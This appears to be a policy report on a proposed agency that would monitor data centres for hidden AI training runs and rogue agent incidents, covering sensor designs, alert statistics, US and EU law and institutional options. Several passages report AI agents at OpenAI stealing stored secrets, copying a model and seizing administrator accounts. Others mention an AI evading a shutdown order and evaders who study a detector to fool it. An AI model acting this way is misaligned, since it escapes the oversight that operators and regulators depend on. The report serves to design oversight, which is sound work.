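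An agency that holds only summaries can still request details. US investigators give the names of people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of possible crime, and financial institutions search their own accounts for matches. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 1,065 such requests covered 6,883 subjects and brought 64,259 positive responses. The agency could similarly send a company's name to every provider without holding any provider's full customer list.

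A second design puts sealed equipment inside the data centre. A power meter or network tap passes its readings to a small computer in a tamper-evident case. The computer runs the detector, stores the raw readings for a few weeks and then deletes them. Once a day, or immediately if the detector finds something, it sends the agency a short signed message with the site's code, the time and the result. The operator can read each message before it leaves. The agency opens the stored readings only to follow up an alert.

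This works only if nobody tampers with the equipment or moves accelerators out of its reach. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could jointly monitor a data centre's perimeter and entrances within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough. Inside, inspectors would probably install their own cameras facing the chips. Network taps are harder to place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes taps that would log random samples of the data entering and leaving each accelerator or server. Tapping individual chips' connections would be very difficult, and taps further out would reveal less. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on a cluster's internal network to back up their gateway, since these could capture the numbers accelerators exchange during a calculation.

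The drawback of sealed equipment is that the agency learns very little from an alert. It can't tell from a one-line message whether a site is training a model or running an unusual batch job. Once the equipment has deleted the readings, the agency also can't search them for something it didn't think of in advance.

A central store would solve both problems. Each accelerator would report its nine standard readings every second to a collecting server on the site, which would sign and encrypt them and stream them to the agency. Software there would run the detectors, and analysts could search the archive. At four bytes per reading, 500 sites with an average of 20,000 accelerators would send

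500 × 20,000 × 9 × 4 bytes = 360 megabytes per second,

or about 11 petabytes a year. A large cloud company could handle that easily, but a new public body might struggle. In return, the agency could compare sites within seconds and test new detectors on old data. Old records can be very valuable, as Anthropic found when it discovered months-old incidents in its saved transcripts.

| | Provider summaries | Sealed equipment | Central store |
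|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Total compute for each large job | An alert, with raw readings on request | Every reading from every chip |
| Delay | About a month | Minutes to a day | Seconds |
| Cost | Low | Moderate, with equipment and visits at each site | High |
| Privacy | Reveals customers' compute use, under a code | Reveals almost nothing until an alert | Reveals the working patterns of every customer |
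| Damage if breached | Rivals could estimate who is planning a large model | A few weeks of readings from one site, and the detector | Years of records from all sites |

Combining summaries with sealed meters looks best for finding hidden training. All large providers would send summaries, and the agency would install sealed meters at big sites whose owners develop AI themselves or say they only run inference. Storing more detailed data centrally doesn't seem worth the damage a breach could do.

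Monitoring AI agents requires a different arrangement, because the useful evidence is in account records and network logs, which are too revealing to export every day. Operators could keep these records for a year and send the agency a daily hash of them. After an incident, the agency could demand the records and use the hashes to check whether anyone had altered them.

### Why the agency's access would attract attackers

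An issue brief from the Atlantic Council (2026) notes that AI companies' cloud systems hold model weights, training data and unpublished research methods, which are only as secure as the weakest component around them. A government connection would add another component, which criminals might try to use to get into the data centre. A developer with something to hide would want a copy of the agency's detector to learn how to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari found that evaders who could study their classifier were much harder to catch.

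Foreign intelligence services would want the readings. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on arms control and AI, warns that even a series of aggregate figures may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Outage patterns may show how reliable a country's computing is. Companies therefore have to consider what a rival could infer from stored data, both today and with future AI.

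Using the same sealed computer everywhere would also mean that a single flaw could expose all 500 sites. In July 2025, researchers found a flaw in a widely used Nvidia software package that affected customers no matter which cloud provider they used. The agency also might not get much help with its security. When the Atlantic Council published its brief in March 2026, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency had lost staff and had no confirmed director, and the government had dissolved the board that had investigated a major break-in at Microsoft.

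Engineers can protect the data centre with a one-way link, an optical fibre with a transmitter at the data centre's end and only a receiver at the agency's end. Someone who breaks into the agency can't send commands back along it. The agency can't send questions or software updates along it either, so it would have to send questions to the operator's staff by another route, and inspectors would have to bring updates in person.

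A one-way link doesn't protect data after it arrives, so the agency should hold as little as possible. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected company check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced data leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that anyone could do the same for frontier computing against a hostile state.

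Access logs also help, but FinCEN's experience shows their limits. In fiscal year 2025, 464 agencies could search its database of bank reports, and searches totalled more than 63.9 million. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could also download the data into their own systems. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that these agencies had to log their staff's access but that FinCEN did not track how they used their copies. Reports can also leak. The FinCEN Files investigation by BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organisations drew on a large collection of banks' reports, which American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* attributes to a FinCEN data leak.

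An AI watchdog should therefore avoid handing out copies, and it should have people outside the investigating team read the logs. It should also divide duties so that no employee can do serious damage alone. Engineers who maintain the detector would not see company names, investigators could not change the detector, and matching a customer's code to its name would take two people from different teams.

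### How many alerts would be real

Suppose the agency checks 500 sites every day, and one site-day in 10,000 contains hidden training. The detector catches 87% of those site-days and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Both detector rates come from simulated tests of a power meter by Kimpson and colleagues, where 87% was the result for the best-hidden runs. A year has 182,500 site-days, and about 18 of them contain hidden training.

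False alerts: 182,482 × 0.001 ≈ 182

True alerts: 18.25 × 0.87 ≈ 16

Only 16 of the 198 alerts a year, or about 8%, are real, because days without a violation far outnumber days with one. Even so, the total is about four alerts a week, which a small team could investigate.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is uncertain. The true rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%. At 0.05%, about 15% of the agency's alerts would be real. At 0.44%, the agency would get around 800 false alerts a year, and only 2% of its alerts would be real.

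Waiting for a second alert at the same site would eliminate most false alerts that occur by chance. If false alerts were independent from day to day, two in a row at an innocent site would happen about once every five or six years across all 500 sites. But some innocent sites might trigger an alert every day, and a single site like that could produce 365 false alerts a year, twice as many as all the chance ones combined. Kimpson and colleagues note that a group of servers that only reads users' prompts, or a long batch job such as a bulk evaluation, may have a rhythm like that of training. They suggest setting the alarm threshold from each site's own readings during periods without training, which could reduce this problem if the agency could be sure that nobody was training during those periods.

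Checking individual jobs would produce far more alerts. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, apparently for half-minute windows. If the same rate applied to whole jobs, an agency that checked a million jobs a day would wrongly flag

1,000,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,600 jobs a day.

If 100 of the million jobs were hidden training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them, and roughly one flag in 300 would be correct. Spending ten minutes on each flag would take about 640 full-time staff. The agency could reduce the number of flags by checking only large jobs. If one job in 1,000 was large enough to check, the agency would get about 31 false flags a day, but it would miss small training jobs.

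Combining two kinds of evidence works better than relying on either alone. Suppose the agency runs the chip classifier only at sites where the power meter has raised an alert. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, the classifier clears all but about six of the 182 false alerts and confirms nearly all 16 true ones, so almost three quarters of the remaining alerts are real. If an evader has stolen the classifier and it catches only 43% of hidden training, about seven true alerts remain, and just over half of the remaining alerts are real.

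The two detectors would not be fully independent, though, because both depend partly on power draw. A scientific program with a regular rhythm might therefore fool both. The agency would do better to pair a power meter with evidence that goes wrong for different reasons, such as accelerator-hours that the operator can't account for. Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring at several levels also makes evasion harder, because a developer has to fool all of them at once.

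If the agency acted only after two signals, it would miss training that only one of them can detect. A sensible compromise is to send an automated question after one signal, and to have an investigator spend much time on the case only after a second signal or an unsatisfactory answer.

### From an alert to a site visit

The table gives one possible schedule. The times are illustrative and run from the first alert.

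| Step | Who decides | Suspected training run | Suspected agent incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated query | Software, following published rules | 1 hour | Immediately, with a phone call |
| Operator's explanation | A case officer | 2 days | 30 minutes |
| Sample check | A senior investigator | 7 days | The same day |
| Site visit | The head of inspections | 14 days | 24 hours |
| Referral to a regulator or the police | The agency's director, with legal advice | 21 days | As soon as another organisation is at risk |

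Software would first check for declared training runs and maintenance. The operator would then receive an automated request to explain what the cluster was doing during a certain period. The request would not include which detector raised the alert, so that a dishonest operator could not tailor its answer. A case officer would then compare the explanation with the provider's summaries.

If the explanation was inadequate, inspectors would examine the stored readings and test a random sample of the declared work. They could also visit the site to count accelerators, look for unmetered cables and interview staff. The agency's legal powers would determine what inspectors could do without the operator's consent.

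Suppose the query and explanation clear 80% of false alerts, and the sample check clears 80% of the rest. For the 198 alerts in the example, the agency would make about 52 sample checks and 23 site visits a year. That workload is manageable, but the estimate assumes that the agency never accepts a false explanation from a guilty operator. OpenAI's staff accepted an innocent explanation for a real warning sign in June 2026. The agency should therefore run sample checks on perhaps one in ten accepted explanations, chosen at random, which would add about 15 checks a year.

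Three weeks is just short enough to catch a 100-megawatt site training with 16-bit numbers before it reaches the Californian threshold. It is far too long for the largest sites, which reach it in less than three days. For these, the agency could agree the procedure for a sample check in advance and carry one out within a day. Daley points out that a system which detects a run only after a developer has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Late detection matters most for a treaty that bans certain runs, because under the European and Californian laws it can still lead to enforcement.

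Two days is too long to wait for an explanation of a suspected agent incident. A frontier model is usually still unfinished two weeks into training, but an agent could copy a finished model to another company's machines in about two hours. At OpenAI, agents read hundreds of stored secrets between the final alert and the start of the shutdown. An agent that has taken over administrator accounts may also be able to alter the logs that investigators need.

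By default, the operator should therefore keep working during a training inquiry until the agency has good evidence. During an agent inquiry, the operator's engineer on duty should first pause the suspicious workload and save its logs, then look for an innocent explanation. Pausing 200 eight-accelerator servers for half an hour loses 800 accelerator-hours, or about 0.001% of what a 100,000-accelerator cluster can supply in a month. Most operators could tolerate a fair number of false alarms with losses that small, as long as the pauses did not cut off customers.

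The agency's duty officer should be able to warn other companies without waiting for the director. Different companies may hold different clues, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. FinCEN already has a fast service for recovering stolen money, separate from its ordinary reports. In fiscal year 2025, victims reported more than $362.6 million in thefts to it, and its partners froze about half. Just over half of the frozen money went back to the victims.

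### Lessons from bank reporting

US banks must file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction may involve a crime. They filed 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. In a June letter, two chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that only 4% of such reports lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

That percentage is old. It comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks about their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports. Among those that kept records, the median share of reports that drew an inquiry from law enforcement was 4%, so about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The institute lobbies for large banks, which want lighter rules, but nobody seems to have better figures. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law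 enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports are useful. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the system, argued in May 2026 testimony that statistics required by a 2020 law had still not appeared.

The 4% figure understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators also search them when they already have a suspect. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a bank's filing. Bank reports are more useful for looking into existing suspects than for finding new ones. The same would probably be true of providers' compute summaries, so the agency shouldn't judge them by how many investigations begin with one.

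Banks also have a reason to report too much. Court (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testified for the Bank Policy Institute that banks face penalties for accidental omissions, which encourages them to file reports of little value. The officials who examine banks aren't allowed to know how investigators use the reports, so they can't reward good ones. An AI watchdog could avoid this by telling operators how each alert ended and by punishing persistent failures instead of single mistakes. US regulators are moving in that direction. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that banks concentrate on higher-risk activity, and in July the Federal Reserve proposed focusing enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

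Banks must separately report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit that regulators set in 1972 and have never adjusted for inflation. GAO calculated that an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Law enforcement used FinCEN's own search system to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. A compute limit would become outdated much faster than the cash limit has.

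The agency shouldn't count on getting company ownership data from FinCEN either. In August 2026, the bureau ended the requirement for US companies to report their beneficial owners, so providers and the agency would have to trace many owners themselves.

### Proving that nothing is happening

An agency that finds no hidden training will have to explain why anyone should believe there is none. Daley compares this to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty that both countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

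Neither number came from a technical calculation. If one of 20 unexplained tremors in a year was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it and seven would have a 35% chance, but no formula could determine which chance was good enough. Daley argues that this was a political judgment about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and expects the same argument over compute.

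The agency can at least say how much a quiet year should reassure people. Suppose officials begin the year thinking there is a 20% chance that one of the 500 sites will hide a training run. The agency would detect such a run 87% of the time, but every alert turns out to have an innocent explanation. The chance that there was a hidden run is now

(0.2 × 0.13) ÷ (0.2 × 0.13 + 0.8) ≈ 3%.

This is a large improvement, but an opponent could still call the system unreliable because of the remaining 3%. The calculation also excludes undeclared sites.

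An explosion in a large underground cavity produces weaker vibrations, which makes it harder to detect. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed to this real weakness and made the most favourable assumptions about how well a cheater could exploit it. Supporters emphasised how hard that would be and what would happen if the cheater was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither could settle the dispute with them.

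Daley worries most that attempts to remove the remaining doubt can make an agreement harder to reach. Companies and governments that fear spying will restrict the monitor's access, which leaves more uncertainty. Critics then have a reason to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis does not necessarily help, because it can extract more secrets from the same data. Biological weapons inspections face a related difficulty because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable trade secrets. Large AI clusters are easier to find than fermenters, but they also mix permitted and sensitive work.

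A domestic agency has an easier task, because a legislature can set requirements that rival governments would have to negotiate. It could decide in advance how large a hidden run the agency must be able to detect, with what probability and within how many days. Daley recommends that independent experts test monitoring systems against agreed methods of cheating and publish the error rates but not the methods. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly to wait that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which companies and governments could begin before they agree on any rules.

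## Legal authority, legal limits and who would run the agency

No American law gives a public body ongoing access to data from inside data centres. The federal government came closest with a requirement to report large clusters, which lasted less than 15 months. Several bills on frontier AI are now before Congress, but they mostly concern models and their developers.

### What the 2023 order required

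President Biden based the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The act also lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their records and premises when necessary to carry it out. Biden told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report under this power. Developers planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe their plans, their protections for the finished model and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power.

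The second duty applied even to owners who trained no models. An agency could have built a register of clusters from these reports, but would have needed other evidence to find owners who did not report.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter any plan to train such a model or acquire such a cluster within the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. Requiring advance notice made sense, because a report on completed runs would arrive long after the largest sites had passed the threshold. But the rule relied on companies' own accounts and gave officials no instruments to check them.

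The department never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duties. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could impose similar duties without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. But the act would be a weak legal basis for an agency. Critics argued that Congress had meant it for production emergencies, not routine regulation, and no court settled the question. The penalties for deliberately ignoring a demand are at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A new president could also revoke the duties again.

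### What the bills in Congress would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a fourth bill, which would give powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

| Bill | Who checks the developer | What officials could see or demand | What officials could stop |
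|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests of models before internal or external use | Releases that seem unacceptably dangerous, and development that exceeds set limits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Evidence for a licence | Any release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | Incident reports, and verifiers' full reports and supporting material | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
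| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly the company itself | Incident reports | A dangerous model, by ordering a shutdown or slowdown |

None of the four would give officials continuous access to computing infrastructure. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not include this power, and the published accounts of the other three do not mention it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how far access on request could go. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could demand whatever unredacted records, staff interviews and system access its assessment reasonably required. It would report to the government at least every six months, and officials could order an extra assessment at any time. A verifier might use these powers to read a cluster's job logs or check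 a power meter. Officials would see the results but would have no live feed from the cluster.

The bill also leaves out companies that matter to the agency. Compute providers that train no models would have no duties, and neither would owners of unregistered clusters unless they had trained or started training a frontier model. Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold as algorithms improved, but not lower it. Rep. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three.

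The SAFE AI Act would come closer to requiring compute accounting. Officials could make companies set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is one of the main inputs. Someone would then have to check how much compute a company had used, and evaluators already working inside the company would be well placed to do so. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers among the bill's provisions. However, most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. At the recent rate of growth, the largest computing capacity at a single site would increase about sixfold in that time.

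The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop. Possible triggers include an AI system that evades a shutdown order, or conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage. Companies would have to build the means to shut their models down, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Using this shutdown mechanism might be faster than cutting off a building's electricity, but only if the company knows where every copy is running. OpenAI needed more than a week to find the last copy in July 2026.

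One older bill does mention continuous monitoring. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Senator Hawley, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. It would also require the department to give Congress proposals within 360 days for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. Those proposals would amount to a plan for something like the agency, but Congress would need to pass another law to create it.

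### When inspectors can enter

Any such law would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and protects companies as well as people. How the amendment affects the agency depends heavily on what the agency collects. Suppose a new law lets it collect power readings and customer logs from a compute provider's 100-megawatt data centre. A meter at the grid connection would measure power twice a second. The logs would record who rented which accelerators, when, and which outside computers their programs contacted.

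Inspectors who enforce regulations can carry out what courts call administrative searches without suspecting a particular business of a crime. In a 1978 case on workplace safety, the Supreme Court held that an inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but can get one by showing that a neutral plan selected the business. The agency's random site checks would fit this rule well.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is even closer to the agency's work. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for six months. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. This requirement need not slow the agency much, since only operators who refuse would need a hearing.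 The Court added that officers who suspect tampering can guard the records until the hearing. The agency could similarly order an operator to preserve its logs while a judge considers the demand.

Governments can skip this step in a closely regulated industry if the law serves a substantial interest, needs warrantless inspections to work and limits what inspectors may do. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that training frontier models does pose such a risk. But cities had licensed and inspected hotels for generations, and the Court still didn't consider them closely regulated, so a new AI licence might not be enough either. Congress would be wise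 to assume the exception doesn't apply and give operators a hearing.

One hearing before installation could be enough for the power meter. The agency might also bypass the operator by getting readings from the grid company. In 2018, a federal appeals court considered a city utility in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes. The judges held that this was a search but a reasonable one, because the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. They warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police might change their answer. The agency's meter would take 1,800 readings in 15 minutes, and the agency would use them to catch violations. However, a data centre is commercial property, which gets less protection than a home. In 1986, the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant,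 a decision that also helps an agency using satellite images.

Customer logs would be harder to collect, because each demand could start a new dispute. Collecting them on a fixed schedule might not help. In January 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data about their hosts every month, because the demand was too sweeping. But in 1974, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. The bank rule seems a closer match for monthly reports on very large computing jobs than for copies of every customer's logs, which look more like the data New York demanded.

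### Records about customers

The customer has interests too, and may not know that the provider is handing anything over. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision on bank records, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they have given to a company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for mobile phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that even seven days of records required one, because they reveal so much about a person's life and nobody really chooses to share them.

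*Carpenter* would probably not stop the agency from collecting totals of compute used, because a bill for 10,000 accelerators is more like a bank statement than a map of someone's movements. Most large customers are also companies, and courts protect companies' privacy less than individuals'. But logs of AI agents' actions, or of what people ask a model, could reveal illnesses, political views and relationships, so the agency should expect to need a warrant for them. The meter raises few privacy problems because it measures the whole site's demand and doesn't record what any individual did.

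Statute may be a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies offering computer storage or processing to the public can tell the government about their customers. It sets several levels of protection:

- With a subpoena that a statute authorises, officials can get a customer's name, address, payment method, length of service and session times.
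- For more detailed records without the customer's consent, they generally need a court order based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation.
- For the contents of stored communications, they should expect to need a warrant.

A provider that voluntarily sent the agency detailed monthly records could therefore break the law. Replacing names with codes might not solve this, because a coded record still concerns a particular customer. The act lets providers volunteer information in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but an AI agent stealing passwords might not meet that test. Congress could write an exception for large computing jobs, and the agency would need one before it could rely on provider summaries.

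The act would probably not cover the meter's total for a building with many customers. It also applies differently when a developer runs a private cluster for its own staff, because the service isn't open to the public. The agency could therefore find it legally easier to get records from developers that own their machines, and those are the developers it has most reason to check.

### Trade secrets and equipment on private land

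*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerns what the government may do with company data after collecting it. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research to sell their products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them or lets competitors benefit from them. Whether it does depends on the confidentiality rules in force when the company submitted the data. Monsanto had a claim for data submitted while the statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted after Congress had announced that others could use it.

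A legislature can therefore avoid most claims by setting the rules in advance. The statute should specify who may see the data, for what purpose and for how long. Customer logs could show when a company began a major project and how much compute it used, which would be valuable to a competitor, while power readings would reveal much less.

The meter also raises a property question. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that a New York law forcing landlords to accept a cable company's equipment took their property, however little space the equipment occupied. If the agency owned the sealed meter and kept it in the server room for years, the room's owner might be entitled to compensation, though probably a small amount. The Court suggested that the answer could differ if landlords owned the installation themselves. The agency could instead make operators buy an approved meter, much as building codes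 make landlords buy smoke detectors, while inspectors control the seals.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a model's developer, including those showing the amount of compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. If the answers are insufficient, officials or independent experts can evaluate the model through a software connection or other technical means, and can ask for its source code. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

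The rules for general-purpose models give the Commission no right to enter a building, whereas European competition law lets its inspectors search business premises and seal rooms. The rules also place duties on the model's developer, not on a separate company that rents out the machines. In the example, the Commission could ask the developer how much compute it had used, but it could not install the meter or require the provider's customer logs. It receives annual energy reports on individual data centres under a different law, but these are too slow and not detailed enough to replace the meter or the logs.

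Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. But the act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers could argue about how far the act covers a model that a company only uses internally. The agency would want data from the building precisely when a developer has not announced a training run.

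American states have also mostly chosen to regulate developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. That approach can improve what companies disclose, but it doesn't give officials a second source of evidence.

### Clusters abroad

The law again treats meter readings and logs differently when the data centre is in another country. A provider ordered to hand over customer records could then have to break one country's law to obey another's. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, an American provider with a site in Ireland may have to give US investigators customer records it controls, wherever the data is stored. European privacy law, however, restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities without an international agreement. China's Data Security Law forbids companies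 to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval.

A meter has to be inside the building, and American inspectors have no right to install one in Ireland without permission. The United States can instead make access a condition of selling chips. In 2024, the Commerce Department created a standing authorisation for foreign data centres to import advanced chips if they accepted conditions including on-site reviews. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could support similar bargains, but neither measure would help with a site full of Chinese chips.

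Other governments may see such conditions as American control over their economies. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Rubio asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, after the White House abruptly restricted new model releases. Governments that accept American meters will probably want something in return, perhaps the right to send European inspectors to sites in Texas. Shared standards for sealed meters and short reports would make this exchange easier, because neither side would need the other's customer logs.

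Federal and state rules can also conflict within the United States. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan to override state rules for three years. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three Commerce bills would now override stronger state laws. A data centre might therefore answer to a federal agency and to several states, each with its own size limits and deadlines.

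### Who would run it

| Possible home | Independence | Expertise | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Weak, because its head serves at the president's pleasure | Model testing and chip exports | Moderate |
| Energy Department | Weak for the same reason | Supercomputers and nuclear security | Strong |
| Security agency | Weak, with little public scrutiny | Hacking and foreign intelligence | Strong |
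| Private auditors | Better from government, doubtful from the companies | Varies, with few experienced firms | Depends on contracts and vetting |
| International body | Better from any one government | Needs staff from many countries | Difficult, because rivals take part |

The Commerce Department is the obvious candidate to run the agency, since it already tests models and polices chip exports. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes its AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as an independent division of the department, but says the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Officials who keep a live map of companies' computing could be asked to do the same. Capacity is another concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that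 a federal check on new models is only as strong as the centre's staff and tools.

Hawley's bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. The department's technical case for running the agency is stronger than its low profile in the debate suggests, because it runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and has long experience of protecting nuclear secrets. Its staff would know how a large cluster normally behaves. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports a more ambitious plan to create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A new department could give monitoring its full attention, but its secretary would be no more independent of the president than existing Cabinet secretaries are.

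Security agencies would be better at protecting the data and at finding hidden sites abroad. The White House has already moved in this direction. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that the director of national intelligence leads the White House's AI task force. But companies and the public could rarely check how a security agency used what it collected. Evidence gathered by secret methods is also hard to use in court, where the accused company can ask how officials obtained it.

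Private auditors could start sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. That deadline would not apply to a compute provider that trains no frontier models. Voluntary audits would raise few constitutional problems because an operator can consent to a search, but it can also withdraw that consent.

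A company that pays its auditor has some influence over it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies chose. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would license only verifiers that had shown they were independent of the industry, and would require them to send each report to the government and the company at the same time. These rules are useful, but there are so few large developers that losing one client could still ruin a verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

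Several people favor placing monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called truly independent monitors within these companies one of the most promising suggestions. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", and someone would have to check that companies comply.

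The best precedent for inspecting computing clusters on site is the resident inspector at a nuclear power station. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting inspectors to plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's owner must give inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission has limited each posting to about seven years so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they supervise.

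Placing two resident inspectors at each of the 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks would require 192 people, which is feasible. They could check seals, count new racks and look for unmetered cables. They could not see what software was doing, so they would still need meters and logs. The nuclear regulator also shows how fragile independence can be. Congress set it up as a commission whose members serve fixed terms, yet President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025 without giving a cause.

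An international body would suit a treaty, because no government would accept its rival's inspectors as the only judges. But it could inspect sites only where its member states allowed it, and a domestic regulator can't wait for them to agree. For domestic rules, a good arrangement might be for a technical body such as the Energy Department to handle detection, while the Commerce Department and the courts decide whether to stop a model. This would separate access to the data from the power to shut a company down.

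### The case against building it

People who accept every claim about the dangers of AI could still oppose this agency because of what it could learn about computer users. Scientists, journalists, political campaigns and religious groups all rely on rented computers, so records of who computes what would partly reveal what people are investigating, planning and saying to each other. Officials could learn that a newspaper had begun analysing a huge leak, or that a government critic had hired a new provider, without reading any messages. People who expect the state to notice such activity may avoid it.

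Promises about how officials will use the data hold only while the law behind them stays in force. People answered the 1940 US census under a promise of secrecy. In 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census returns, and the Census Bureau later gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A future government facing a crisis would likewise inherit the data an AI watchdog had collected in calmer years.

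The government also uses AI itself, which adds to the concern about power. If the agency watched every private cluster but no military or intelligence ones, the state could become the only institution able to train powerful models unobserved. The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work immediately, without needing the agreement of the department's AI security chief. Hawley's bill asks for policy options that include nationalisation. A president with live data on every AI company and the power to halt any of them could favour loyal companies and cripple the others, giving AI safety as the official reason.

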